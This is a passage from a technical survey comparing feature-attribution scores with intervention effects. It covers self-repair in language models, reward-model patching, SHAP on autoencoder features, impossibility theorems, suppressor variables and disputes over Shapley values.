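scoreᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∂y/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the part's original output, aᵢ′ is the replacement and y is the model's output. The score includes indirect effects because the gradient passes through the later parts. However, it assumes that those parts respond in proportion to the change. Integrated gradients, with the replacement as its baseline, relaxes this assumption.

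### An example with a backup

Suppose a model has four parts, E, A, B and C, and outputs a score of 9. E comes early and detects a signal that A and B depend on, but adds nothing to the score directly. A adds 6. B is a backup that adds 5.5 minus three quarters of A's output, which comes to 1 while A is working. C adds 2 regardless of the others. Without E, both A and B add 0.

| Part | Direct attribution | Score after removing the part | Drop |
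|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 7 |

A supplies two thirds of the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1.5, because B's contribution then rises from 1 to 5.5. Removing a part at random would lower the score by 2.9 on average, so removing the part with the highest attribution lowers it less than a random choice would. The rank correlation between attribution and the drop in score is −0.4. Removing A and B together lowers the score by 7, although the drops from removing each one alone add up to only 2.5.

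The backup explains only part of the negative correlation. If B always added 1 while the signal was present, removing A would cause the full drop of 6, but the correlation would still be −0.2, because E has the largest effect and no direct contribution.

The disagreement doesn't depend on nonlinearity either. Every part in this example responds in proportion to its inputs, so attribution patching with a replacement of zero gives exactly the four measured drops. Attribution patching would fail if B stayed at 1 until A's output fell below half and then switched on, because the gradient estimate for A would be a drop of 6, while the true drop would still be 1.5.

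### Self-repair in language models

Language models contain backups like B. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the direct effect minus the actual drop. If an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. By this measure, A's self-repair is 4.5. Removing a useful part can also lower the output by more than its direct effect, because later parts do worse without it. The paper's term for this is downstream breakage.

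A standard test case uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports how much each group of heads added to the gap between the two names' logits, before and after removing the three main name movers.

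| Attention heads | Intact model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Total | 2.31 | 2.07 |

The three heads contributed 2.52, but the total fell by only 0.24. About half of the compensation came from the known backups. The rest came from the other heads, which together had been pushing towards the wrong name and stopped. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had earlier traced 39% of the self-repair on this task to two heads that normally push against the right name.

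*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) objects that deleting a part tests only one size of change, so it can't show whether a backup switches on at a threshold or responds in proportion. In the four-part example, halving A's output would cause a drop of 0.75 if B responded in proportion, but 3 if B switched on only when A fell below half its normal output. The paper adds that direct attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, which is why earlier studies found backups only in late layers. A low direct score is therefore weak evidence that an early layer is unimportant.

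### The reward-lens comparison

In April 2026, Nadaf published reward-lens, a software library for studying reward models, and used it to compare direct attribution with patching in two models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers and 64 sublayers. Nadaf used one pair of answers each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced the sublayers' outputs one at a time with those from the rejected answer, and recorded the change in the rating each time. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of this change and the size of the direct attribution, with the p-value in brackets.

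| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |

Four of the six correlations are negative, and three of those have p-values below 0.05. (The caption of Nadaf's table gives these counts as three and two, which doesn't match the table's figures.) A simple correction for running six tests lowers the threshold to about 0.008. Only Skywork's result for helpfulness meets it, and that result is below random. The other two results with p-values below 0.05 are possibly below random, and the remaining three are no better than random.

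Even the smallest p-value probably overstates the evidence, because it treats the 64 sublayers as independent. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, late layers had the highest attribution and early layers had the largest patching effects, so much of the correlation may reflect a single trend with depth. The last three MLPs had the highest attribution, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points of reward. The first two MLPs and the first attention sublayer had the largest patching effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09. For correctness, the largest patching effects in Skywork came from attention sublayers nearer the middle, in layers 11, 9 and 14.

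The average correlations in the abstract, −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, come from three pairs of answers per model. The abstract mentions about 695 pairs per model just before giving these figures, but Nadaf used those for other analyses. The larger set confirms half of the pattern, since the final MLP was among the ten sublayers with the highest attribution in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and all three qualities. It is unknown whether early layers lead on patching equally often. Nadaf acknowledges that the figures describe specific examples, but considers the overall conclusion, that attribution does not predict patching effects, robust enough to report.

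The result also depends on the choice of correlation coefficient. For ArmoRM on correctness, the ordinary linear correlation was +0.42 (p = 0.0005), while the rank correlation was +0.125. Nadaf attributes such differences to a few sublayers with extreme values.

### Why attribution and patching disagreed

Nadaf gives two reasons for the disagreement. First, the residual stream is redundant, so other paths can make up for a missing late MLP, but nothing later can replace what the early layers do. Second, attribution measures how much a part adds to the rating, while patching measures whether the rating depends on that part to stay high.

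Nadaf writes that the late MLPs with the highest attribution, including the last one, had almost no patching effect. Redundancy can't explain this for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the weighted sum come after it, so no later part could have compensated. The reason may be the choice of replacement output. If the last MLP adds about 5.6 points to the ratings of both answers, copying its output from one to the other changes nothing. Direct attribution measures a part's contribution relative to zero, while this kind of patching measures it relative to the rejected answer. Repeating the test with zeros as the replacement, which the library allows, would show whether this is right.

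Direct attribution also uses only the last token, whereas Nadaf's patching replaced a sublayer's output at every token. An early layer may mostly process the words of the answer, and attention then carries the results to the last token. Direct attribution does not include this contribution in the early layer's score.

Some of the large early effects may also be damage from the patching itself. Patching the first MLP changed the rating by 30.31 points, whereas the average difference between preferred and rejected answers for helpfulness was only 6.4. If patching had only made the preferred answer look like the rejected one, the change would likely have been closer to 6.4. But patching combined the words of one answer with the first MLP's output for another, which does not occur in normal use and so creates a distribution shift inside the model. The library includes a patching tool that flags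 such abnormal states, but Nadaf describes the comparison as using the basic patching test.

### SHAP scores for autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable concept. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed studied these features in GPT-2 Small, an older language model. They trained two small classifiers called probes, one linear and one a neural network, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the features.

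They scored 116 features by their importance to each probe. Then they pushed GPT-2 along each feature and recorded the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these intervention effects, and an asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Scores | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
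|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe: its own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural probe: integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural probe: gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the size of an effect weakly but better than random, and its direction no better than random. Yet the three methods agreed fairly well on the neural probe, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness because methods with similar formulas produce similar errors. On the linear probe, the three formulas are mathematically identical, so the methods would agree perfectly even if all of them were wrong.

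The formula for the linear probe also suggests why the scores failed to predict direction. A feature's overall score is its weight in the probe times the difference between its average activity in the sentences under study and in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages of 0.52 and 0.50, its score is +0.04. A different background sample with an average of 0.54 would make the score −0.04. The probe's weights don't have this problem and predicted direction much better.

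Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared the overall scores with ablation effects in 100 individual sentences. For the linear probe, the average correlation with the size of the effect was −0.269, apparently below random. It became +0.285 when they left out features that were inactive in the sentence. They had included the features with the highest overall scores in every comparison, and many of these were inactive, so ablating them had no effect. The negative correlation therefore came largely from how they selected the features.

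The correlation for direction stayed negative without the inactive features, at −0.311 for the linear probe and −0.438 for the neural probe. These values are below random, but the 100 sentences are not independent tests because the features with the highest overall scores were candidates in every sentence. Those features' scores might also change sign with another background sample.

In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP scored 0.792 on a scale where chance gives 0.5. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, it scored 0.520, no better than random. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that attribution methods located watermarks more easily than their absence.

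Even a perfect explanation of the probes might have done poorly in this comparison, because the scores measure what a probe relies on, but the intervention effects come from GPT-2, which may use the features differently.

### Matching the score to the intervention

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how much a mismatch between score and intervention can matter. The study uses a model of the fly's visual system with only 604 types of connection between cells, so Dhawan could ablate each type separately and compare the attribution scores with a complete set of measured effects. The tests covered ten trained versions of the model and two responses to moving patterns.

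Dhawan replaced a connection's signal either with zero or with its average over other films. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one connection carries a constant signal of 10, and another switches between −2 and 2 as the picture changes. Setting the constant signal to zero may have a large effect, but replacing it with its average changes nothing. Replacing the varying signal with its average removes all the information it carried.

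The table gives the rank correlation between scores and effects for each of the two responses.

| Method | Scores for zero, tested with zero | Scores for zero, tested with the average | Scores for the average, tested with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.900 and 0.886 | 0.190 and 0.062 | 0.884 and 0.860 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.777 and 0.614 | 0.122 and 0.007 | 0.565 and 0.385 |

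When the test used a different replacement from the one assumed in computing the scores, the correlations fell almost to zero. Adjusting the scores to the test restored nearly all of the agreement for attribution patching but only part of it for integrated gradients, possibly because adjusted integrated gradients scales all 604 connections together, while the test changes one at a time. With a third replacement, the signal from the other moving pattern, the correlation for adjusted integrated gradients was 0.638 for one response and only 0.118 for the other.

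Scores could still be useful when their correlation was near zero. Even with mismatched replacements, an average of at least 44% of the 20 most important connections were in the method's own top 20, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

Scores that correctly measure the effect of removing each connection may also fail to identify a small set of connections that works alone. Dhawan kept the highest-ranked connections and set all the others to zero. Even when the ranking came from the measured effects of removing each connection, restoring the model's behaviour took a median of 320 of the 604 connections.

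### Token edits in reasoning models

Integrated gradients did better in a test that used the same reference point for scores and ablations. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how a user's suggestion affects two reasoning models. The models judged ethical dilemmas, and some prompts suggested that the person describing the situation was in the wrong. Im and colleagues trained a module to imitate the effect of adding or removing this suggestion by making a small edit to the model's activity at each token. They scored the edits with integrated gradients, then removed them one at a time and measured how the model's predictions changed.

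In each text, the test covered the five edits with the highest scores and five chosen at random. The median rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model, clearly above random. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so a good part of the agreement arose because larger edits tend to have larger effects. This selection of edits probably also raised the correlations, since it left out many with middling scores.

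Integrated gradients followed a path from no edit to the full edit, and the ablation replaced an edit with no edit. The score and the ablation therefore used the same baseline, as in Dhawan's adjusted comparison.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph links autoencoder features in different layers, and each link is weighted by an estimate of how much one feature affects the other. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, built such graphs for a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their features describe whole turns of a conversation, which keeps the graphs small. They checked the links by nudging the earlier feature and measuring the change in the later one.

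The test covered the 40 strongest links in each graph, using 300 conversations and three kinds of autoencoder, for 36,000 interventions in total. The predicted direction was right nearly 100% of the time, and at least 95% of the time in every graph, while random guessing would be right about half the time. The weights also correlated substantially with the sizes of the effects, though less so in longer conversations. But the test left out the weaker links and used small nudges of a fixed size, which suit weights based on gradients.

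*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used attribution graphs to change the output of FLUX, an image-generation model. FLUX often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red along with three others, which they chose either from the attribution graph or by simpler rules. They generated 240 images for each rule.

| Choice of the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
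|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph led the next-best rule on colour by 5.4 percentage points. This difference was not statistically significant, but the features selected with the graph destroyed the object less often. The comparison did not include a random set of three features, so it doesn't show how much better than chance the graph was.

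Another of their experiments had a control closer to random. Suppressing the top-ranked feature in a graph for reflections removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images, while suppressing two much lower-ranked features from the same layer changed none of the 85. Features with very low scores are an easier control to beat than random ones, but the result does show that the ranking contained information about what the model used.

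### Learned scores and a circuit benchmark

Another approach is to learn the scores by running interventions during training. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) start with equal scores for all parts. At each training step, they choose at random how many parts to keep and partly replace the outputs of the rest with activity from a different input. They then adjust the scores so that the highest-scoring parts better preserve the original output. Training with many different numbers of parts produces a single ranking.

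The method was tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, which covers tasks such as arithmetic and the choice between two names. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts, replaces all the others, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, where 0 is the result with everything replaced and 1 is the result for the full model. The final score is the area under the curve of these results as the share of parts kept rises from 0.1% to 100%.

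Matryoshka Attribution led the benchmark with 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. Both are far above the score of about 0.25 that Arora and colleagues estimate for a random ranking. A random selection preserves almost nothing until it includes half of the parts, and the curve then rises to 1, which gives an area of 0.5 × 0.5.

However, a ranking that matched the full model at every size would score only about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected parts often favour the right answer by a much wider margin than the full model does. The benchmark gives higher scores for wider margins, although a faithful selection would match the full model's margin. Arora and colleagues recognise that the margin has no upper limit, and they added a measure that only checks whether the selected parts still favour the right answer, with more weight on small selections. On this measure, their standard version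 scored higher than integrated gradients for some kinds of part and slightly lower for others. The standard version also has an advantage on the benchmark because its training closely resembles the test.

The benchmark results are another reason not to rely on agreement between methods. The gradient methods that scored poorly ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did but ranked MLP blocks quite differently, so comparing only the attention heads would not have revealed the problem.

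### When a negative correlation is an error

A negative correlation shows that an attribution method is wrong only if the score and the intervention are supposed to measure the same thing. They must concern the same output, cover the same tokens, use the same replacement and treat the responses of later parts in the same way. In Nadaf's comparison, the score and the intervention cover different tokens, treat the responses of later parts differently and probably use different replacements. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's comparison, they concern different outputs. Neither result shows that the method computed its own quantity incorrectly.

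In Dhawan's study, changing the replacement assumed by the scores alone raised the average correlation for attribution patching from 0.126 to 0.872. A mismatch between the score and the intervention could plausibly explain other poor results too, but each one needs its own test. If the correlation is still poor when the score and the intervention are defined the same way, as it was for integrated gradients on one of the fly model's responses, the method's approximation is a more likely cause.

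Whether the result is an error also depends on what someone claims based on the score. The last MLP can add 5.60 points to a rating even if patching that MLP has no effect. It doesn't follow that the rating depends more on the last MLP than on any other part, and Nadaf's patching results contradict that claim for the replacement used. An engineer who wants to change a rating by replacing one sublayer's output needs to know the effect of that replacement. A ranking that reliably correlates negatively with such effects would mislead the engineer, even if every score in it is arithmetically correct.

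## What can be proved about attribution methods

Experiments test attribution methods on particular models, but a theorem can show what a whole family of methods cannot do, usually by constructing a model on which those methods go wrong. Such models may be rare in practice, so the theorems in this section, and the earlier ones on feature leakage and signed scores, do not establish how common failure is in trained models. Most prove that scores can be uninformative, which corresponds to "no better than random". Only a few of the constructions below produce a reversed ranking.

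### Complete and linear methods

People often read an attribution score as showing whether the output would change if a feature changed. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods cannot reliably show whether such changes affect the output for rich classes of models.

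The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ add up to the difference between the output for the input x and the average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), it gives feature j the score that feature would get if fⱼ were the whole model. Together, the two properties determine the score in such a model. With a single baseline point x′, the score is fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ), which compares two values of fⱼ and gives no information about its slope at xⱼ.

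The table gives four models of how income x contributes to a loan score. The applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0. Each model consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0.8.

| Model | Below 0.8 | Above 0.8 | SHAP or integrated gradients score at x = 1 | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 1.25x | 1 | 1 | None |
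| D | −0.25x | x − 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A and B both have a score of 1 but opposite local behaviour. Suppose a reader who sees this score answers "rises" with probability p. The reader is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B. These two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and flipped a coin.

The general proof works in the same way. For any two kinds of behaviour near xⱼ, Bilodeau and colleagues adjust the slopes further away until both models get the same score. They conclude that

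specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the worst-case probabilities of a right answer for models with the first behaviour and models with the second. Random guessing already achieves a total of 1.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question, since otherwise there would be nothing to adjust. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, as it does for moderately large neural networks. Purely linear models are too simple for the theorem to apply.

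The theorem concerns small changes, so it does not explain the poor deletion scores in earlier sections. Setting income to the baseline value of 0 lowers the output by exactly 1 in models A, B and C and by 0 in model D. All four scores would therefore be perfect under a deletion test that uses this replacement.

### Trained networks and direct queries

A worst-case bound could depend entirely on unusual models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied an average case. They took models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, drew the coefficient a from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the score at x = 1 with the sign of the slope. The signs disagree more than a quarter of the time but less than half.

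The sign is even less useful than that suggests. If n = 2 and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30.2% of the time. Someone who always answered "the output falls", without computing a score, would be wrong 30.9% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the feature's attribution score predicted the direction of the change in output, and whether the scores identified features with unusually large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than random on the tabular data, but were also close to random on images. The image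 result is narrow because it concerns only the effects of single pixels, which are usually tiny.

The simplest way around the theorem is to query the model directly. At an income of 1.1, models A, B and C output 1.1, 0.9 and 1, which answers the question. But a model's output could change sharply between the points tested, so a guarantee also requires a limit on how steeply it can change. With such a limit, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check 10 features together and detect an output change of more than 1% over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient if the change in question is small enough.

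The theorem also does not cover methods that are not complete. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that integrated gradients is not complete on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes along the path from the baseline to the input, causing jumps in the output that the gradient does not reflect. With 200 steps along the path, the scores missed the true total by a median of 47%, or 17% when Nguyen held the choice of subnetworks fixed.

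Even so, the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. This is probably not because they escape the theorem, since these tests measure the effect of removing tokens, which the theorem does not cover, and the size of the shortfall was only weakly related to how well a ranking did.

### Simpler models

If rich models are the problem, scores should be more useful when the model is known to be simple. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a version of this. They start with all the models someone considers possible and keep those that agree with the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could classify other inputs.

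Suppose f(0) = 0 and the gradient at 0 is 1. If f can be any smooth function, f(1) could still have any value. If the slope can change by at most 0.5 per unit, f(1) must lie between 0.75 and 1.25.

Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative when both gradients and curvature are low. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for shallow ones. The gradient result might explain why adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes, improved gradients so much in the DiffROAR experiments. This link is tentative because the theorems are about tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work.

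### Suppressor variables

A feature can matter to a model without being related to what the model predicts. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give the example of a disease that is equally common in both sexes but has a marker whose normal level differs between them. A model can use sex to correct the marker for this difference, which makes sex a suppressor variable, like the surroundings of the darkened area in Zhou and colleagues' photographs.

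To put numbers on this, let y be +1 for patients with the disease and −1 for everyone else, and let r be +1 for one sex and −1 for the other. The marker is x₁ = y + r, and the data record sex as x₂ = 0.5r. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ equals

w₁y + (w₁ + 0.5w₂)r

To recover y exactly, the model needs w₁ = 1 and w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −2. Sex therefore gets twice the weight of the marker in magnitude. If y and r are independent and evenly split, the marker alone allows 75% accuracy, sex alone allows 50%, and the two together allow 100%.

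The size of a weight depends on its feature's units, but multiplying the weight by the feature's value doesn't remove the problem. A patient with y = 1 and r = −1 has a marker value of 0. With a baseline of 0, SHAP and integrated gradients give the marker a score of 0 and sex a score of 1, attributing the diagnosis entirely to sex.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a noisier version, in which the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best possible classifier has weights in the ratio

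w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

One of their settings has c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, which gives weights of 0.703 and −0.711 after scaling. The unrelated feature again gets slightly more weight than the informative one. Gradients, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to the suppressor. A few methods give it exactly zero, including the activation pattern, which is the covariance between each feature and the model's output.

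### Benchmarks with suppressors

The 2021 study tested this on 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal appeared in the two left corners and a distractor in the two upper corners, so the upper right corner contained only the distractor. Wilming and colleagues measured how well each method separated pixels related to the label from the rest, on a scale where chance gives 0.5. At the strongest signal, LIME and two methods based on shuffling features reached only about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the activation pattern was almost perfect.

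Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to neural networks and harder problems, using 64 by 64 pixel images of T and L shapes on noisy backgrounds. They compared 16 methods with random scores, two edge filters and the raw image. Popular methods often did not do significantly better than the random scores or the edge filters. On smooth backgrounds, a Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the methods, both when the shapes could move and rotate and when the label depended on the combination of two shapes. The filter was hard to beat here because the shapes were much sharper than the backgrounds.

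Most methods did worse on smooth backgrounds than on pixel-by-pixel noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors, because in a smooth background the pixels outside a shape reveal the noise inside it. But in three of their four problems, they also changed how strongly the shapes stood out, so suppressors may not explain the whole difference.

### Is crediting a suppressor a mistake?

These benchmarks count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. Wilming and colleagues justify this by how people read explanations. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

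But the score correctly describes what the model does. If the patient above were recorded as the other sex, with the marker still at 0, the output would change from 1 to −1 and the diagnosis would reverse. A method that gave sex a score of zero would hide this, so it would be unfaithful by the usual definition. The 2021 study distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its relation to the label, and deliberately tests the second. A low score on its benchmarks is therefore evidence that people could misread a method, but weak evidence that the method misdescribes the model. The 2023 analysis also shows that a deletion test assigns importance to the suppressor, so deletion tests and these benchmarks will sometimes favour different methods.

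*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes methods that credit suppressors as attributing importance to "variables unrelated to the target". That is a serious fault for someone trying to discover the causes of a disease, but if an auditor wants to know whether a model uses sex, the method should credit sex even when it is a suppressor.

Correlated features also make rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider two features that carry nearly the same information, so that some equally good models rely more on the first and others on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when someone retrains the model, and one that never changes must be wrong about some of the models. The only way to avoid both is to leave the two features tied. They checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings in 68%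 of 77 public datasets. That figure is a frequency of instability, and a ranking can change with every retraining while describing each model correctly. (They also write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity to be incompatible, which is wrong, since SHAP has both properties.)

### Gradients of logits

The softmax function converts a classifier's logits zᵢ, one for each class, into probabilities:

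pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number can depend on the input. Adding g(x) to every logit, where g is any differentiable function, changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g.

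This freedom is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a classifier has two classes, with z₁ = 4a + 3b + 2c + d and z₂ = 0. Adding g = −3a − b + c + 3d to both gives

z₁ = a + 2b + 3c + 4d

z₂ = −3a − b + c + 3d

The difference between them is still 4a + 3b + 2c + d, so every probability is unchanged. But the gradient of z₁ now ranks the features d, c, b, a, the reverse of their effects on the probability. With all four features at 1, this ranking would get the worst possible score on a deletion test that records the probability and the best possible score on one that records z₁. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy.

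*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the same alteration to a convolutional network. It makes the logits depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer, while the probabilities and any heatmaps based on them stay the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for using gradients of the probabilities. The problem also doesn't affect differences between two logits, such as those used to score the parts of language models, because g cancels out.

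Nobody adds g on purpose in ordinary training, and logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a trained network's logits also contain a rough model of what images of each class look like. When they trained networks to improve this model, the gradients became more structured and explained more. When they made the model worse, the gradients became less structured and explained less. If they are right, a sensible-looking logit gradient may partly reflect what typical images of a class look like rather than how the network tells classes apart.

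### Modified backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, LRP and related methods use altered gradient rules to work backwards through a network. Nie, Zhang and Patel argued in 2018 that guided backpropagation partially reconstructs the input image, largely regardless of the network's decision. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) identifies a related problem that gets worse with depth.

Passing scores back through a layer amounts to multiplying them by a matrix. Under some of the altered rules, this matrix has no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards rank 1, so every starting point leads to the same pattern of scores, apart from its overall size.

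For example, suppose each layer turns a pair of scores (u, v) into (2u + v, u + 2v). An explanation of class 1 starts at (1, 0) and becomes (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and then (41, 40). An explanation of class 2 starts at (0, 1) and ends at (40, 41). After four layers the two explanations are almost identical, although they didn't overlap at the start. Negative entries can prevent this. Under the rule (u − v, u + v), the same starting points become (−4, 0) and (0, −4) after four layers, which still don't overlap.

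The paper proves that deep Taylor decomposition must converge in this way. PatternNet is prone to the same convergence, and the available theory did not settle whether PatternAttribution is. DeepLIFT was the only modified method tested that did not converge. The simplest form of LRP equals gradient times input in common networks and does not converge either.

When convergence is strong, the weights of the later layers hardly affect the map, which helps explain why some of these methods do badly on the weight-randomisation check. A method can do badly on that check without its rankings being worse than random, and several versions of LRP did well in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test.

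### The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values appeal to theorists mainly because no other scores satisfy a certain set of fairness conditions. Huang and Marques-Silva use a logical definition of relevance to argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and it is irreducible if no smaller part of it is sufficient. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

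*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four faults that can occur:

- An irrelevant feature has a Shapley value other than zero.
- An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one.
- A relevant feature has a value of zero.
- A relevant feature has a value of zero while an irrelevant one does not.

A model with two features, each 0 or 1, is enough to produce all four. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 2 if x₂ = 1 and −2 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

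To find the Shapley values, average the output over the unknown features, with all four inputs equally likely.

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. Learning x₂ first raises the average by 1, and learning it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting x₁ to 0 changes it to 2. On this input, Shapley values therefore rank the two features in the opposite order from their intervention effects.

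The published examples use classifiers, which need more features to show the effect. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree with four features in which the irrelevant one has the largest absolute Shapley value. It also argues that the value's sign cannot mean the feature is pushing against the prediction, because an irrelevant feature plays no part in changing the prediction. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a feature should get no importance if no method for selecting a sufficient set of features could pick it.

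A defender of SHAP can most reasonably dispute that last demand. In the example, x₂ changes the output by 4 whenever x₁ = 0, and the Shapley value deliberately averages over cases in which x₁ is unknown. It correctly measures how much learning x₂ changes the expected output, averaged over the order in which someone learns the features. But it is the wrong measure for someone who wants to know which features settle this prediction, and few people who look at a SHAP chart will be asking about changes in the expected output.

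*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that Boolean functions on which the two answers conflict exist for any number of variables, but it leaves how such functions are distributed, and so how often the conflict occurs, to future research.

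## How often comparisons with random are left out

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by running a random control alongside the attribution methods. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many attribution papers include such a control. The closest evidence comes from three large reviews of how researchers evaluate explanations.

### What the reviews counted

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 that introduced a method for explaining a model. They read the main text of each paper, but not the appendices, and recorded how the method was evaluated. In 33% of the papers, the only evidence was anecdotal, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. A quantitative evaluation appeared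 in 58% and a user study in 22%, and some papers had both.

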